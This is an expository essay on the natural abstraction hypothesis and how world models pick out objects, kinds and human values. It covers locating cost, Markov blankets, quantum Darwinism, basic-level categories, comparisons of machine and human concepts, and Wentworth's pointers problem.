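The parity of the row, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s, is also easy to locate, because a short program can add up the cells and return the remainder after dividing by two. But someone who has seen 1,023 of the cells has a 50% chance of guessing the parity wrong, so the redundancy error for each half of the row is one bit.

Parity also fails mediation. The two halves of the row start out independent, but once you know the parity of the whole row, you can work out the right half's parity from the left's, so the halves now share one bit of dependence. Whether the universe contains an odd number of electrons is a similar fact. It has a very short definition, but no planet or galaxy holds any evidence about it.

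One reason the two tests agree as often as they do is that the same features help with both. Copies of a thing shorten its locator and let separate parts of the world reveal it. Duration also shortens the locator, and it can make a thing natural over time. If the marked cell keeps its bit while the rest of the row keeps changing at random, the row now and the row an hour from now both reveal the bit. In the general case Wentworth and Lorell describe, some component of a system is almost certain to persist while the rest gets scrambled, and that component is approximately a natural latent between the starting state and the final one.

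If the parts are moments in time, a lasting landmark can therefore be both easy to locate and a natural abstraction, even if nothing else in the world reflects it. A spin that changes direction every microsecond is easy to locate but is not a natural abstraction.

### Values and extents

A natural latent is a variable, so locating it means returning a value, such as 20°C or "red". A goal about a particular thing often requires the thing's extent, the region it occupies. For example, an agent can't protect a stone if it knows only the stone's temperature.

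With 16 scattered copies, reading the value takes about 6 bits because any copy will do. Outlining the copies takes about 116 bits, because it means specifying all 16 positions and there are about 2^116 ways to choose 16 cells from 1,024. If the 16 cells are adjacent, reading still takes about 6 bits, but outlining takes only 10. The table leaves out the fixed instructions, which are about the same length in every row.

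| Variable | Bits to read its value | Bits to list the cells involved | Natural latent over separate parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit copied into 16 adjacent cells | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Bit copied into 16 random cells | 6 | 116 | Yes |
| Color of two 10-cell blocks | 1,029 with a decoder, 20 by role | 20 | Yes |
| Bit in the marked cell | 0 | 0 | No, unless the parts are moments |
| Parity of the whole row | 0 | 0 | No |
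| Parity of a random set of cells | About 1,024 | About 1,024 | No |

Probabilities can also reduce the bits needed for an outline. If the model includes them, a program can use 6 bits to find one copy and then return every cell that always matches it, which outlines all 16 scattered cells without a list. In a single arrangement with no probabilities, the same rule would return about 520 cells, because about half of the other 1,008 cells match by chance.

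Outlining a thing this way gives the region where its latent is readable, which may not be the region that people mean. You can read a person's genome from their skin, but also from hair on a barber's floor and from a file on a laboratory's server. Most of a person's cells are red blood cells, which contain no DNA, so the region where the genome is readable would leave them out and include the barber's floor. Other latents, such as the position and movement of the body, would give better outlines, but naturalness alone doesn't tell the agent which latent to use.

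### "One of those"

The same reasoning applies to kinds. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* describes a customer in a foreign country who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender points at a drawing of the drink to check, then serves what the customer expected. They have agreed on a category from one or two examples, although the drink belongs to a huge number of possible categories.

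The proposed explanation is that both of them sort the drinks they can see into groups. Drinks in the same group share a natural latent, and different groups have no information in common. If the drinks can be sorted this way, there is only one way to do it, because two drinks must be in the same group exactly when they share information.

This gives a short definition of a kind, "whatever group this one belongs to", which consists of the address of one example plus a fixed program. An address for one human brain takes about 277 bits, far fewer than the 100,000 bits we supposed for an explicit definition of a person. If the designers supply the example, the definition doesn't need to include the address. Kinds that take many bits to define in terms of particles could therefore take few bits to define by example, for an agent whose model already contains the probabilities.

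The sorting depends heavily on what the agents already know. Beer and cider both contain alcohol and water, so they share information, and the rule would put them in the same group. The post's answer is that the customer and the bartender have background knowledge in common and look only for what the drinks share beyond it. This works only if they have the same background knowledge and already divide the world into the same individual drinks. If the bartender's background knowledge doesn't include alcohol, "one of those" could get the customer any alcoholic drink in the bar.

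## How do mutual information, boundaries and redundant records pick out objects?

An agent that has to protect a flower needs to know where the flower ends, and a natural latent such as its genome doesn't specify that boundary. Physicists, biologists and philosophers have proposed other ways to pick objects out of a low-level description of the world. These methods measure how much information crosses a boundary, how well a thing's current state predicts its future, how many records of the thing exist, or how much knowing about it shortens a description of everything else.

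### A boundary that lets little information out

In *Pointing to a Flower*, Wentworth imagined a molecule-level simulation of a garden. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start, and a program must then track that flower. At any later time, the program should be able to list the particles in the flower or draw it without the background, even if it has moved, grown or bloomed.

Wentworth rejected six simple definitions of a particular flower. It can't be the molecules that were inside its boundary at the start, because most of them get replaced. It can't be whatever occupies the original region, because flowers move, or whatever looks the same, because flowers wilt and resemble each other. Defining it as a recurring pattern fails if the garden has only one flower, and defining it as a connected region of high density fails if someone puts the flower in a bucket of water. The sixth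 definition was the contents of cell membranes that enclose the flower's DNA, plus a thin layer around them. But expansion microscopy, a technique that swells a specimen, can burst the cells, and Wentworth thinks the result is still the same flower.

His own definition divides the world into the variables inside a boundary, the variables far away and the noisy ones in between. The noise wipes out most of the detail about the inside, so distant things depend only on a summary, such as the flower's shape and color. The boundary extends through time as well as space. The right boundary is a local minimum, where any small change would increase the amount of information the summary must contain.

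Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the flower's surface and a million to describe how its cells are arranged. If the boundary moves with the flower, the summary needs only the 1,000 bits, because only they matter to anything far away. If the flower moves and the boundary stays behind, the summary needs the million bits too, because they predict how the cells are arranged in the flower, which is now outside the boundary and almost unchanged.

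This definition handles all six counterexamples. For example, the arrangement of the cells outlasts the individual molecules, and water wipes out fine detail at least as well as air does. The agent doesn't have to know the arrangement. Someone looking at a flower can expect its veins to have the same layout tomorrow without knowing that layout.

Wentworth addressed two problems with the definition. In a deterministic world that an agent knows exactly, no variable gives information about another, so he required the summary also to predict what would happen far away if someone changed something inside the boundary. The definition might also pick out gerrymandered objects, because a strange boundary, such as one that follows every particle that interacts with the flower, might need an even smaller summary. He therefore proposed adding the complexity of the boundary to the information in the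 summary, which is much like counting the length of a locator.

A commenter objected that a petal is an object too, and asked how the program could know that the user wasn't pointing at one. Wentworth agreed that the petal's boundary should also be a local minimum, and answered that the boundary drawn at the start settles which object the user meant. He did not think the boundary of the flower's north half or of a particular cubic meter of air would be a local minimum. If you point at a cubic meter of air in a light breeze and ask where it is five minutes later, the answer could be the same place, 300 meters downwind or wherever its molecules have gone.

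The definition therefore gives an agent a list of candidates, and the designers have to point to the one they mean. Pointing can distinguish a flower from a petal, because they differ greatly in size. But each cell is probably a local minimum too, so the flower without one particular cell may also be one, and nobody can draw a boundary by hand precisely enough to rule that candidate out. Wentworth had not tested his idea on a simulated flower, which would take too much computation. He suggested trying it on a wave, which, like a flower, moves, changes shape and replaces its material.

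### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, the inside gives you no further information about the outside. This is the mediation condition for natural latents, with the blanket as the mediator. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle uses blankets to define what counts as a thing.

But blankets are everywhere. In a grid where each cell affects only its neighbors, every cell has a blanket made of nearby cells at nearby times, whatever the cells are doing. Johan Bruineberg and colleagues objected in 2022 that interesting systems appear to have many blankets, and that finding one depends on substantial choices by the modeler.

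Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, accept that having a Markov blanket isn't enough to make something an object. The usual extra requirement is that the blanket always consist of the same elements. They consider this both too strict and too loose, because it rules out a flame, which burns new material as it moves along a fuse, but allows any segment of the fuse to count as an object.

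Beck and Ramstead propose choosing the blankets that give the simplest description of the whole system. Their algorithm labels each small element as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change over time, but an element can't go from object to environment without passing through the boundary. A few hidden variables summarize each group, and the object's variables can't directly affect the environment's. The algorithm searches for labels and simple rules of motion that together explain the data. They ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the best result.

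On a simulated fuse, the method usually labeled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. It stopped finding an object when the flame went out. Some runs instead chose the burned part of the fuse, but those runs explained the data less well. These results support the idea that a Markov blanket can move through matter, which critics had doubted.

In the other tests, the algorithm's objects matched ordinary objects less well. Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. In the most common solution, the object was whichever ball was moving. In another, the ball on one side was the object, the ball on the other side was the environment, and the stationary balls were the boundary. In the Lorenz system, a single point moves unpredictably between two loops. The algorithm labeled the point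 "object" near one loop and "environment" near the other. These labels are a useful description of the motion, but they don't separate one thing from another.

Beck and Ramstead also simulated a soup of particles that forms something like a cell. The algorithm found five objects: the initial disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. When the membrane grew rotating, tail-like structures, its label changed. An agent that used these labels to protect the membrane might conclude that the membrane had ceased to exist, although it had only changed shape.

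### How well a thing predicts itself

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, wanted a way to recognize living things that doesn't depend on features like cell membranes. They define an individual as something that carries information from its past into its future. Let S be the state of a system and E the state of its environment at one moment, and let S′ be the system's state at the next. They measure three quantities:

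- organismal individuality, I(S′;S), is how much the system's state tells you about its next state;
- colonial individuality, I(S′;S|E), is how much it tells you if you already know the environment;
- environmental determination, I(S′;E|S), is how much the environment tells you if you already know the system.

The table gives the values in bits for a system and an environment that each hold one random bit.

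| How the system gets its next state | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies an environment that changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies an environment that never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Becomes 1 if the two bits differ, otherwise 0, with a randomly changing environment | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The organismal score is the same whether the system keeps its own bit or copies an unchanging environment, but the system has its own memory only in the first case. Krakauer and colleagues found similar patterns in a noisy version where they varied the strength of these influences. When the system's next state depended mainly on the combination of its own bit and the environment's, organismal individuality largely disappeared but colonial individuality remained.

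None of this determines where an individual ends. Krakauer and colleagues concede that both individuality scores never fall as the system expands to include more of its surroundings, so nothing scores higher than the whole universe. They write that precise boundaries would require a penalty for size. Ranking things by how easy they are to locate has a similar flaw, since the whole universe is the easiest thing to locate.

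Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) adjusted for group size in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* by dividing a group's organismal score by its number of species. They simulated ecosystems in which each species' success depends on the populations of the others, running 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations at each mutation rate. Groups of five or six species had the highest score per species at mutation rates up to 0.03. Groups of three scored highest at 0.04, and single species scored highest at 0.042 and 0.045. No population was stable above about 0.05.

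This shows that a group can predict its own future better than its members do separately, even when nobody builds groups into the simulation. But the best group size depends on how you penalize size. Suppose groups of one, two and three species score 1, 2.4 and 3.3 bits. Dividing by size gives 1, 1.2 and 1.1, so a group of two is best. Subtracting half a bit per species gives 0.5, 1.4 and 1.8, so a group of three is best.

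### Charging for the location of a descendant

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, uses locating cost directly in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same rule. Two exact copies of a pattern have the same contents, so no measurement of the contents can distinguish them. Doubrovinski instead intervenes on one copy and counts the two as separate individuals if the other never changes.

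To find what a region becomes, he looks for later regions that meet four conditions. A short program must be able to find the later region, given the starting region, its surroundings and the rule. The later region must reveal nearly everything about any change someone might have made to the starting region. It must also be connected, and close to the smallest size that meets the other conditions.

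He illustrates this with a rule that sets each cell to 1 if an odd number of its four neighbors are 1, and otherwise to 0. After 8 steps, a pattern in a square 4 cells wide becomes four exact copies, each 8 cells from the original position. The whole affected area would count as a descendant if there were no limit on size, and many sets of cells scattered across it would also count if there were no penalty for location.

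Connectedness is needed to rule out what Doubrovinski calls chimeras. One example combines the outer half of the left copy with the outer half of the right copy. Together, the halves have as many cells as the original and determine it completely, and a very short program can find them. But they are 17 cells apart after 8 steps, and from then on a disturbance to one copy never reaches the other. The locating-cost prior would give this chimera nearly the same weight as a real copy.

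Doubrovinski states that Claude, an AI model, wrote the definitions, proofs and text under his direction, so the general theorems deserve independent checking. The copying and the chimera are easy to verify by hand on a small grid. Because the rule copies every pattern in the same way, his additional test for preferred boundaries doesn't distinguish the original square from any other square of the same size. His method can follow a region that someone chooses, but this rule gives no reason to choose one.

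### Dividing a system where it shares the least

In a 2014 paper on consciousness, the physicist Max Tegmark looked for the way to split a physical system into two parts that leaves the least mutual information between them. This split should separate the world into independent objects. He considered every mathematically possible split, including ones that don't correspond to regions of space.

The mutual information between the parts of a system depends on which variables we use to describe it. Suppose two bits always agree but are otherwise random, so they share one bit of information. We can also describe this system by the value of the first bit and whether the two bits agree. The second variable is constant, so these two variables share no information, even though the system is the same.

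In quantum physics, a similar change of variables can remove all the mutual information between the parts of any system whose exact quantum state you know. If you are uncertain of the state, some may remain, but for a pair of quantum bits it is never more than about a quarter of a bit, which occurs when three of the pair's four possible states are equally likely and the fourth is impossible. Tegmark also tried to make the parts as independent as possible in both their current states and their interactions, but the resulting parts never changed.

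So a criterion based on independence needs another rule for which divisions are allowed. Requiring the parts to be regions of space rules out the relabeled bits. Natural latents also need someone to choose the parts.

### Records in the environment

The physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism addresses why different observers agree on what they see. We usually observe an object by intercepting a small fraction of the light that has bounced off it, and someone else can learn the same facts from another fraction. According to the theory, a property becomes objective when the environment contains many records of it.

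The quantity to measure is the mutual information between an object and a fraction of its environment. Suppose a dust grain is equally likely to be found in either of two positions, and 1,000 photons bounce off it. Each photon carries a faint record of the position, so the best measurement of one photon gives the right answer 72% of the time. One photon shares 0.29 bits with the grain, ten share 0.91 and twenty share 0.99. With more photons, the mutual information stays very close to 1 bit until you have about 980 of them.

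This flat stretch is the plateau the theory predicts, and its height is the amount of information everyone can obtain. Since twenty photons are enough, the 1,000 photons contain about 50 separate records of the grain's position. Only the complete set of photons shares more information with the grain, 2 bits, because it also contains purely quantum correlations. Jess Riedel and Zurek calculated that sunlight records the position of a micrometer-sized grain about 100 million times in a microsecond. Researchers have also observed redundant records on a small scale, in the carbon nuclei around an electron spin in diamond.

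The grain's position is approximately a natural latent over the photons, because any batch of twenty reveals it and two batches are independent once you know it. The two theories therefore overlap a lot, but quantum Darwinism explains which properties of a given object become public, not which collections of matter are objects. It assumes that the grain is already separated from the photons and that the photons are already divided into batches. It also favors properties that light can reach. A flower's outline has many more records than the arrangement of the cells inside it, but Wentworth's definition uses that arrangement to track the flower.

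### Patterns that shorten a description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in 1991 that a pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it, if it allows a shorter description of some data than listing every item. For example, a picture of 10,000 black or white dots takes 10,000 bits to list. If the picture is a set of stripes with 10% of the dots flipped at random, we can describe the stripes in perhaps 100 bits and list the errors in about 4,690. If half the dots are flipped, listing the errors takes 10,000 bits, so describing the stripes saves nothing.

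One objection is that different patterns can fit the same data equally well. A more detailed rule for the picture might take 1,926 bits and get only 5% of the dots wrong, which would take 2,864 bits to correct. The total would be 4,790 bits, the same as for the less detailed rule. Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about which of two such patterns is the real one.

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross (2007) made the test stricter. Roughly, a pattern must also help us predict unobserved cases, and it must give information that we couldn't get more efficiently from other patterns. This excludes a flower minus one of its cells, because it doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't predict from the flower and the cell. A petal passes because it can fall off while the rest of the flower stays on the stem.

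Beck and Ramstead defend their choice of the simplest description in the same way. Calling a cluster of particles a proton is useful because the label lets you predict its charge and mass. A label that shares no information with your observations can't help you predict them.

A thing can be cheap to locate and still fail this test, because compression counts the bits that knowing about the thing saves elsewhere.

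### Comparing the criteria

The next table applies all these criteria to six things. The flower takes up 10 cubic centimeters, the petal 0.1 cubic centimeters, and the wave 10 cubic meters. The air is one cubic meter in the middle of a still room at an even temperature. The landmark is the electron nearest the densest point in the universe, and its spin changes at random. The scattered set is 100 atoms chosen at random from the whole Earth. The bit counts cover finding a thing's place by the earlier methods, but not specifying the time or a rule for following it. The other entries are judgments from the definitions, since nobody has run these tests on real flowers.

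| Thing | Locating cost (bits) | Natural latent | Minimal boundary | Predicts itself | Many records | Shortens descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 284 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Petal | 291 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wave | 264 | Yes, over time | Probably | Only if the system can move | Yes | Yes |
| Cubic meter of air | 268 | Temperature only | No | Temperature only | Temperature only | Temperature only |
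| Spin of the landmark electron | Few | No | No | No | No | No |
| 100 scattered atoms | About 16,000 | No | Yes, if complexity is free | Yes | No | No |

The most serious disagreement is over the air. It has 100,000 times the volume of the flower, so its address is 17 bits shorter and its weight is 100,000 times greater. But nothing changes at its edges, so moving them a few centimeters would not affect the temperature or how much you could predict. An agent guided by address length alone would therefore prefer an arbitrary box of air to the flower, unless the designers' examples excluded it.

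The electron's spin fails the other tests because nothing else depends on it and it doesn't last. Even if the spin were steady, so that its present state perfectly predicted its future state, it would leave no records in the environment and barely shorten a description of the world.

Both the flower and the petal meet all the criteria, but the criteria rank them differently. The flower takes 7 fewer bits to locate because it is larger. Krakauer's scores can't rank the petal above the flower that contains it, but they can't rank the flower above the garden either. The flower and the petal are separate local minima in the boundary test, which doesn't rank one above the other.

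The wave is a problem only for a score that follows fixed variables. The wave soon leaves any one patch of a lake, so the state of the water there gives less and less information about where the crest is. Doubrovinski considers this a weakness of Krakauer's approach, though he calls his comparison provisional. Beck and Ramstead's moving labels solve the problem, as they did for the flame.

The scattered atoms' present state predicts their future state because most of the Earth's atoms are in solid rock and stay near their neighbors. If each atom provides a certain amount of information about its own future, 100 of them provide about 100 times as much. Dividing by group size, as Rajpal and colleagues did, shows that the group does no better than one atom. The boundary test has a similar weakness. If each atom has a minimal boundary, moving any of the 100 boundaries adds information, so the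 whole set passes unless the test penalizes it for the 16,000 bits needed to specify it.

That penalty doesn't exclude a scattered set that a short rule generates, such as Doubrovinski's chimera. Requiring objects to be connected would exclude such sets, but it would also exclude a pair of shoes.

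## Are the things people value natural abstractions, and are they cheap to locate?

People think of a pair of shoes as one thing because they wear both at once, which you couldn't learn by measuring the shoes alone. The criteria for picking out objects don't refer to people, so even if a flower meets all of them, that doesn't show that the criteria pick out what people care about. The categories people use are one place to look for evidence, since it's hard to value a kind of thing you can't tell apart from other things.

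### Why most people say "bird"

Most people who see a picture of a chair call it a chair, although "furniture" and "kitchen chair" would also be correct. Psychologists call this preferred level of description the basic level. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) argues that the basic level reflects the structure of the world, against the view that young children perceive a continuum and learn from adults how to divide it. The paper's reason is that some attributes tend to occur together. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur. If all combinations of attributes were equally common, knowing one attribute wouldn't help you predict the others.

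In their first experiment, 200 students listed attributes of 90 kinds of object from nine hierarchies, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. Twenty students saw each name, and the researchers kept an attribute if at least six of them wrote it down. The basic categories were the most general ones whose members had many attributes in common. Other experiments found that members of a basic category have similar shapes, that people handle them with similar movements, and that children name things at this level first.

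Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, looked for a formula that would predict the basic level. Suppose 100 animals include five bats and 20 birds, two of which are robins. Only the bats, the robins and 16 of the other birds can fly. The table compares four ways to score a category by how strongly it is associated with flying.

| Category | Chance that a flying animal is in it | Chance that a member flies | Category utility | Mutual information with flying (bits) |
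|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 100% | 23% | 0 | 0 |
| Bird | 78% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Robin | 9% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The first score always favors the most general category, and the second tends to favor the most specific. Corter and Gluck's own score, category utility, measures how much a category helps you guess the features of its members:

CU = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

Here P(c) is the share of things in the category, P(f) is how common a feature is overall, P(f|c) is how common it is within the category, and the sum runs over all features. The squares come from assuming that people guess a feature as often as it occurs. If you guess "flies" for 23% of animals at random, you will guess it correctly for 0.23², or about 5%, of all animals. Once you know that an animal is a bird, the figure rises to 81%. Only one animal in five is a bird, so the average gain is 15 percentage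 points. Corter and Gluck report that the formula correctly predicted the basic level for both everyday categories and artificial ones from learning experiments. Mutual information ranks the three categories in the same order, which connects this work to natural latents.

Basic categories also tend to have shorter and more common names in English than the categories above and below them. Corter and Gluck think the names are short because the categories are useful. Ordinary kinds therefore have short descriptions in the vocabulary people have built up. They could still be hard to locate in a world model written in particles, where nobody has found a short definition of a chair.

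The preferred level also depends on the person. Rosch and colleagues had chosen kinds of tree, such as oak and maple, and kinds of bird, such as eagle and sparrow, as candidates for the basic level of living things, partly because the first plant names in a language tend to refer to groups like these. But Tversky and Hemenway, in *Objects Parts and Categories*, give "bird" as the basic level. When Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested experts in their own field, the experts used more specific names as often as basic ones and categorized things just as quickly at either level. Rosch later raised doubts about the attributes themselves in *Principles of Categorization*, because "you eat on it" is an attribute of tables only for someone who knows about people and meals.

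This is compatible with the world having natural divisions, since it may have them at several levels at once. Condensation, which stores shared information in layers, would keep files for both birds and sparrows. Which level someone finds most useful depends on what they know and do. An agent that learned the same layers as people could still choose the wrong one when asked to protect "the birds".

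### Color words as compression

Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018) tested whether color words are an efficient code. A speaker sees a color and says a word, and a listener uses the word to guess the color. Two equally common words can carry at most one bit, and eight can carry three, so a larger vocabulary allows better guesses but uses more bits. For any number of bits, information theory sets a limit on how good the guesses can be. Zaslavsky's team studied how speakers of English and 110 other languages named 330 color chips, and found that the languages came close to this limit.

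This is good evidence only that human categories are efficient summaries for people. The researchers measured the quality of a guess by how similar the guessed and actual colors look to people. Three types of receptor in the human eye reduce light's continuous range of wavelengths to three numbers. A bee, which sees ultraviolet light, would need a different set of words to reach its own limit of efficiency. Green may therefore be a natural abstraction for creatures with eyes like ours but not for every agent that models light.

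### Do machines form the same categories?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the categories of more than 40 language models with human categories from three classic psychology studies, including two by Rosch. The studies cover 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", in 34 categories. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers sorted the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories and scored how well the clusters matched the categories, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 a perfect match.

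The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input layers and 0.55 for whichever layer matched best. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

The match was much worse within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the embedding of "robin" was closer than that of "penguin" to the embedding of "bird". For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2, and BERT's was only 0.38. The embeddings grouped items roughly as people do, but often didn't reflect which members people consider typical. This test compares embeddings of isolated words, so a model could do badly on it and still answer correctly when asked which bird is more typical. It also required access to the models' internals,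 which excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that the models compress more efficiently than people do. Their measure adds the bits of information an item's category gives about it (5.1 bits for 34 categories of equal size) to the average squared distance between the items and the center of their category. Every model's clusters scored better than the human categories, but part of that advantage comes from the clustering method, which minimizes those squared distances. The scores did not predict how well the models did on a standard knowledge test.

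Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found that vision models do not capture all the levels at which people distinguish things, from fine to broad, and that further training on judgments generated to imitate people's improved the match.

Some researchers think that agreement will grow with scale. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. One objection is that the networks may agree because they all learn from data that people shaped. Photographers choose what to photograph, writers use human categories, and even satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed to show what interested them.

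The results for word embeddings make this objection hard to dismiss. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that learns only from which words appear near each other, matches human categories about as well as modern models do. A system can therefore learn most of the category "bird" from text alone. But people write about birds in similar ways partly because birds are alike, so the structure in the text may come from the world. These experiments can't separate the two explanations. To do that, we would need to test which concepts a system learns from data that no person selected or described.

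Wentworth expects abstractions to depend on data in this way. His example is that people who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but would recognize it as a distinct thing as soon as they saw some. On this reading, the natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts a mind can easily acquire, so finding that two minds have different concepts doesn't refute it. That makes the hypothesis more plausible but also harder to test.

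### Valuing what you can't observe

Even if machines share our everyday categories, an agent still has to connect them to what people want, and people mostly want things they can't observe directly. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world too high. The AI may then conclude that he doesn't mind genocide as long as it stays out of the news.

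He models a person as an agent that chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)|a], where X is all the variables in the person's world model. Most of these variables are latent. For example, people can't see a tree's atoms or a stranger's happiness, so they infer trees and happiness from light and sound. When they care about one of these variables, they care about its actual value, not their estimate of it, so deceiving them into thinking the stranger is happy doesn't give them what they want.

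A latent variable is part of a model, and the world may contain nothing that corresponds to it. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, no arrangement of particles makes their wish come true. An AI that uses the person's model to interpret the wish repeats the person's mistakes, while an AI that uses its own model may have no variable for the wish to refer to. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model.

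Watching what the person does can't settle this. Suppose you hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is happy, and nothing you do can affect them. Let g be the value you place on their happiness. Since g doesn't depend on your action,

E[u + g|a] = E[u|a] + E[g]

If your friend fares the same whatever you do, your choices don't reveal whether you care about them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls predicting such values from a limited sample the value generalization problem. He argues that human values are structured so that we can infer some from others. For instance, if you know someone is saving for a train ticket because they miss their sister, you can predict that they would also want her to recover from an illness.

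Natural latents give a partial answer to the pointers problem. If a person's latent is natural over things that the AI also predicts, and the person and the AI make the same predictions, the AI's model is guaranteed to determine that latent. Trees probably qualify, because anyone can learn about other trees by examining one. Ghosts don't qualify, and the theorem doesn't cover what the AI should do for someone who cares about them.

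A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that no general rule for matching models can settle what to do when something a person values turns out not to exist, because the answer depends on what the person would want. People often make such discoveries and have views about how to respond, and the commenter argues that the AI should learn from those views. De Blanc's method for ontological crises instead chooses the translation that best preserves predictions, without using the agent's preferences about how to translate.

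### Are values themselves natural?

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argued that human values may be a natural abstraction. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people contains their values, but to use them as a goal you would also need a locator, which specifies where in the simulation they are. The same is true of trees, he notes. Yet in neural networks trained to predict their data, researchers have found a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. If a network stores a million such features, selecting one takes only 20 bits, however long a molecular definition of a tree would be.

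Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had given reasons to doubt that this would work for values. *Thou Art Godshatter* described human desires as by-products of natural selection, which could not build creatures that simply aimed to have descendants and instead gave them many separate drives, such as curiosity, friendship and a liking for sweet food. *Value is Fragile* argued that leaving out any one of these could ruin the result. For example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might fill the universe with copies of a single excellent experience.

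Wentworth replied that evolution also made trees, which are just as messy inside, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He thinks people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values, but only about a 10% chance that current methods would go on to produce an AI that pursues those values.

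The two arguments are partly about different questions. One is whether a distant civilization that never met us would come to have our values, or even think of them. Yudkowsky's account of evolution is a good reason to expect that it wouldn't. The other is whether a mind that deals with people would need a concept of what they want. This is plausible because the concept would help it predict what they do. Similarly, an alien that had never met humans would have no reason to imagine the exact shape of their bodies, but it would store a shorthand for that shape soon after meeting some.

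"Whatever this person wants" can be a short description, even if a full list of what they want would be very long. The description needs about 277 bits to specify where the person's brain is, some more to specify the time, and a general method for working out an agent's goals from its physical state. The method is the same for everyone, so its length doesn't grow with the complexity of anyone's values. This is an inference from the definitions, and it has a large gap because nobody has written such a method. What people do, what they say they want and what they would want after long reflection also often differ, and the shortest method might return the wrong one.

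Wentworth later narrowed his claim to say that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He says his 2020 essay did a poor job of distinguishing this from a claim about values themselves. He gives the narrower claim a probability of at least 85% and is agnostic about whether values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. For example, two people need to share a concept of liberty in order to disagree about how much it matters.

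Yudkowsky's position has also become more specific. In 2022, he wrote that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he said he wouldn't be surprised to find recognizable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected less agreement between AI and human concepts about action, and least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is a reflective concept, because ease is not a property of the environment. He considers human values heavily reflective.

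Another commenter replied that an AI that predicts people has to model their internals anyway, and would therefore need some representation of their values. A third compared this to predicting the mistakes students will make on a math problem, which is easier if you know the right answer. Wentworth replied that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that models humans, although the mind would not use it the way we do. This seems right, and it means that an AI could know about human values, but it leaves open whether the AI would adopt them.

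Wentworth argues that if natural abstraction fails, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal language would be a very long program, so training would have to be extremely precise to instill it. In the worst case, the translation would not fit in the system at all. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%. One way to state their disagreement, then, is that they differ on how hard human concepts are to locate, measured by program length in the AI's internal language rather than in terms of physics.

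### The original and the copy

Wentworth's narrower claim is most plausible for kinds, such as trees. But people also value particular things. If a machine made an atom-for-atom copy of a museum's painting, many people would still care which one they were looking at.

An original painting, like your grandmother's copy of a book, takes more bits to locate than "any object with this picture on it", so an agent that had only a photograph would accept a copy. But if the world model includes the past, the extra instruction can be as short as "take the earliest". The original may therefore take fewer bits to locate than one particular copy among a million.

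Normally, you can find out which painting is the original from the museum's files, its staff or old photographs, so which one it is would be close to a natural latent over these records. If a thief swaps the paintings at night and no record of the swap survives, you can't tell which is which from anything else in the present world. Which one is the original is then no longer a natural latent over present things, although a locator that follows the original through time can still find it. A visitor who came to see the original would still have reason to mind the swap.

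The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He held that if something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it that goes beyond the amount of value it contains. Someone who cares only about the amount should be willing to destroy a good painting whenever this would produce a slightly better one. Cohen thought this misses what it is to value a thing. He called his attitude to valuable things particular valuing, and distinguished it from personal valuing, which depends on a thing's connection to your life. His example of personal valuing was a pencil eraser that he had used for decades and would not have wanted to exchange for a better one.

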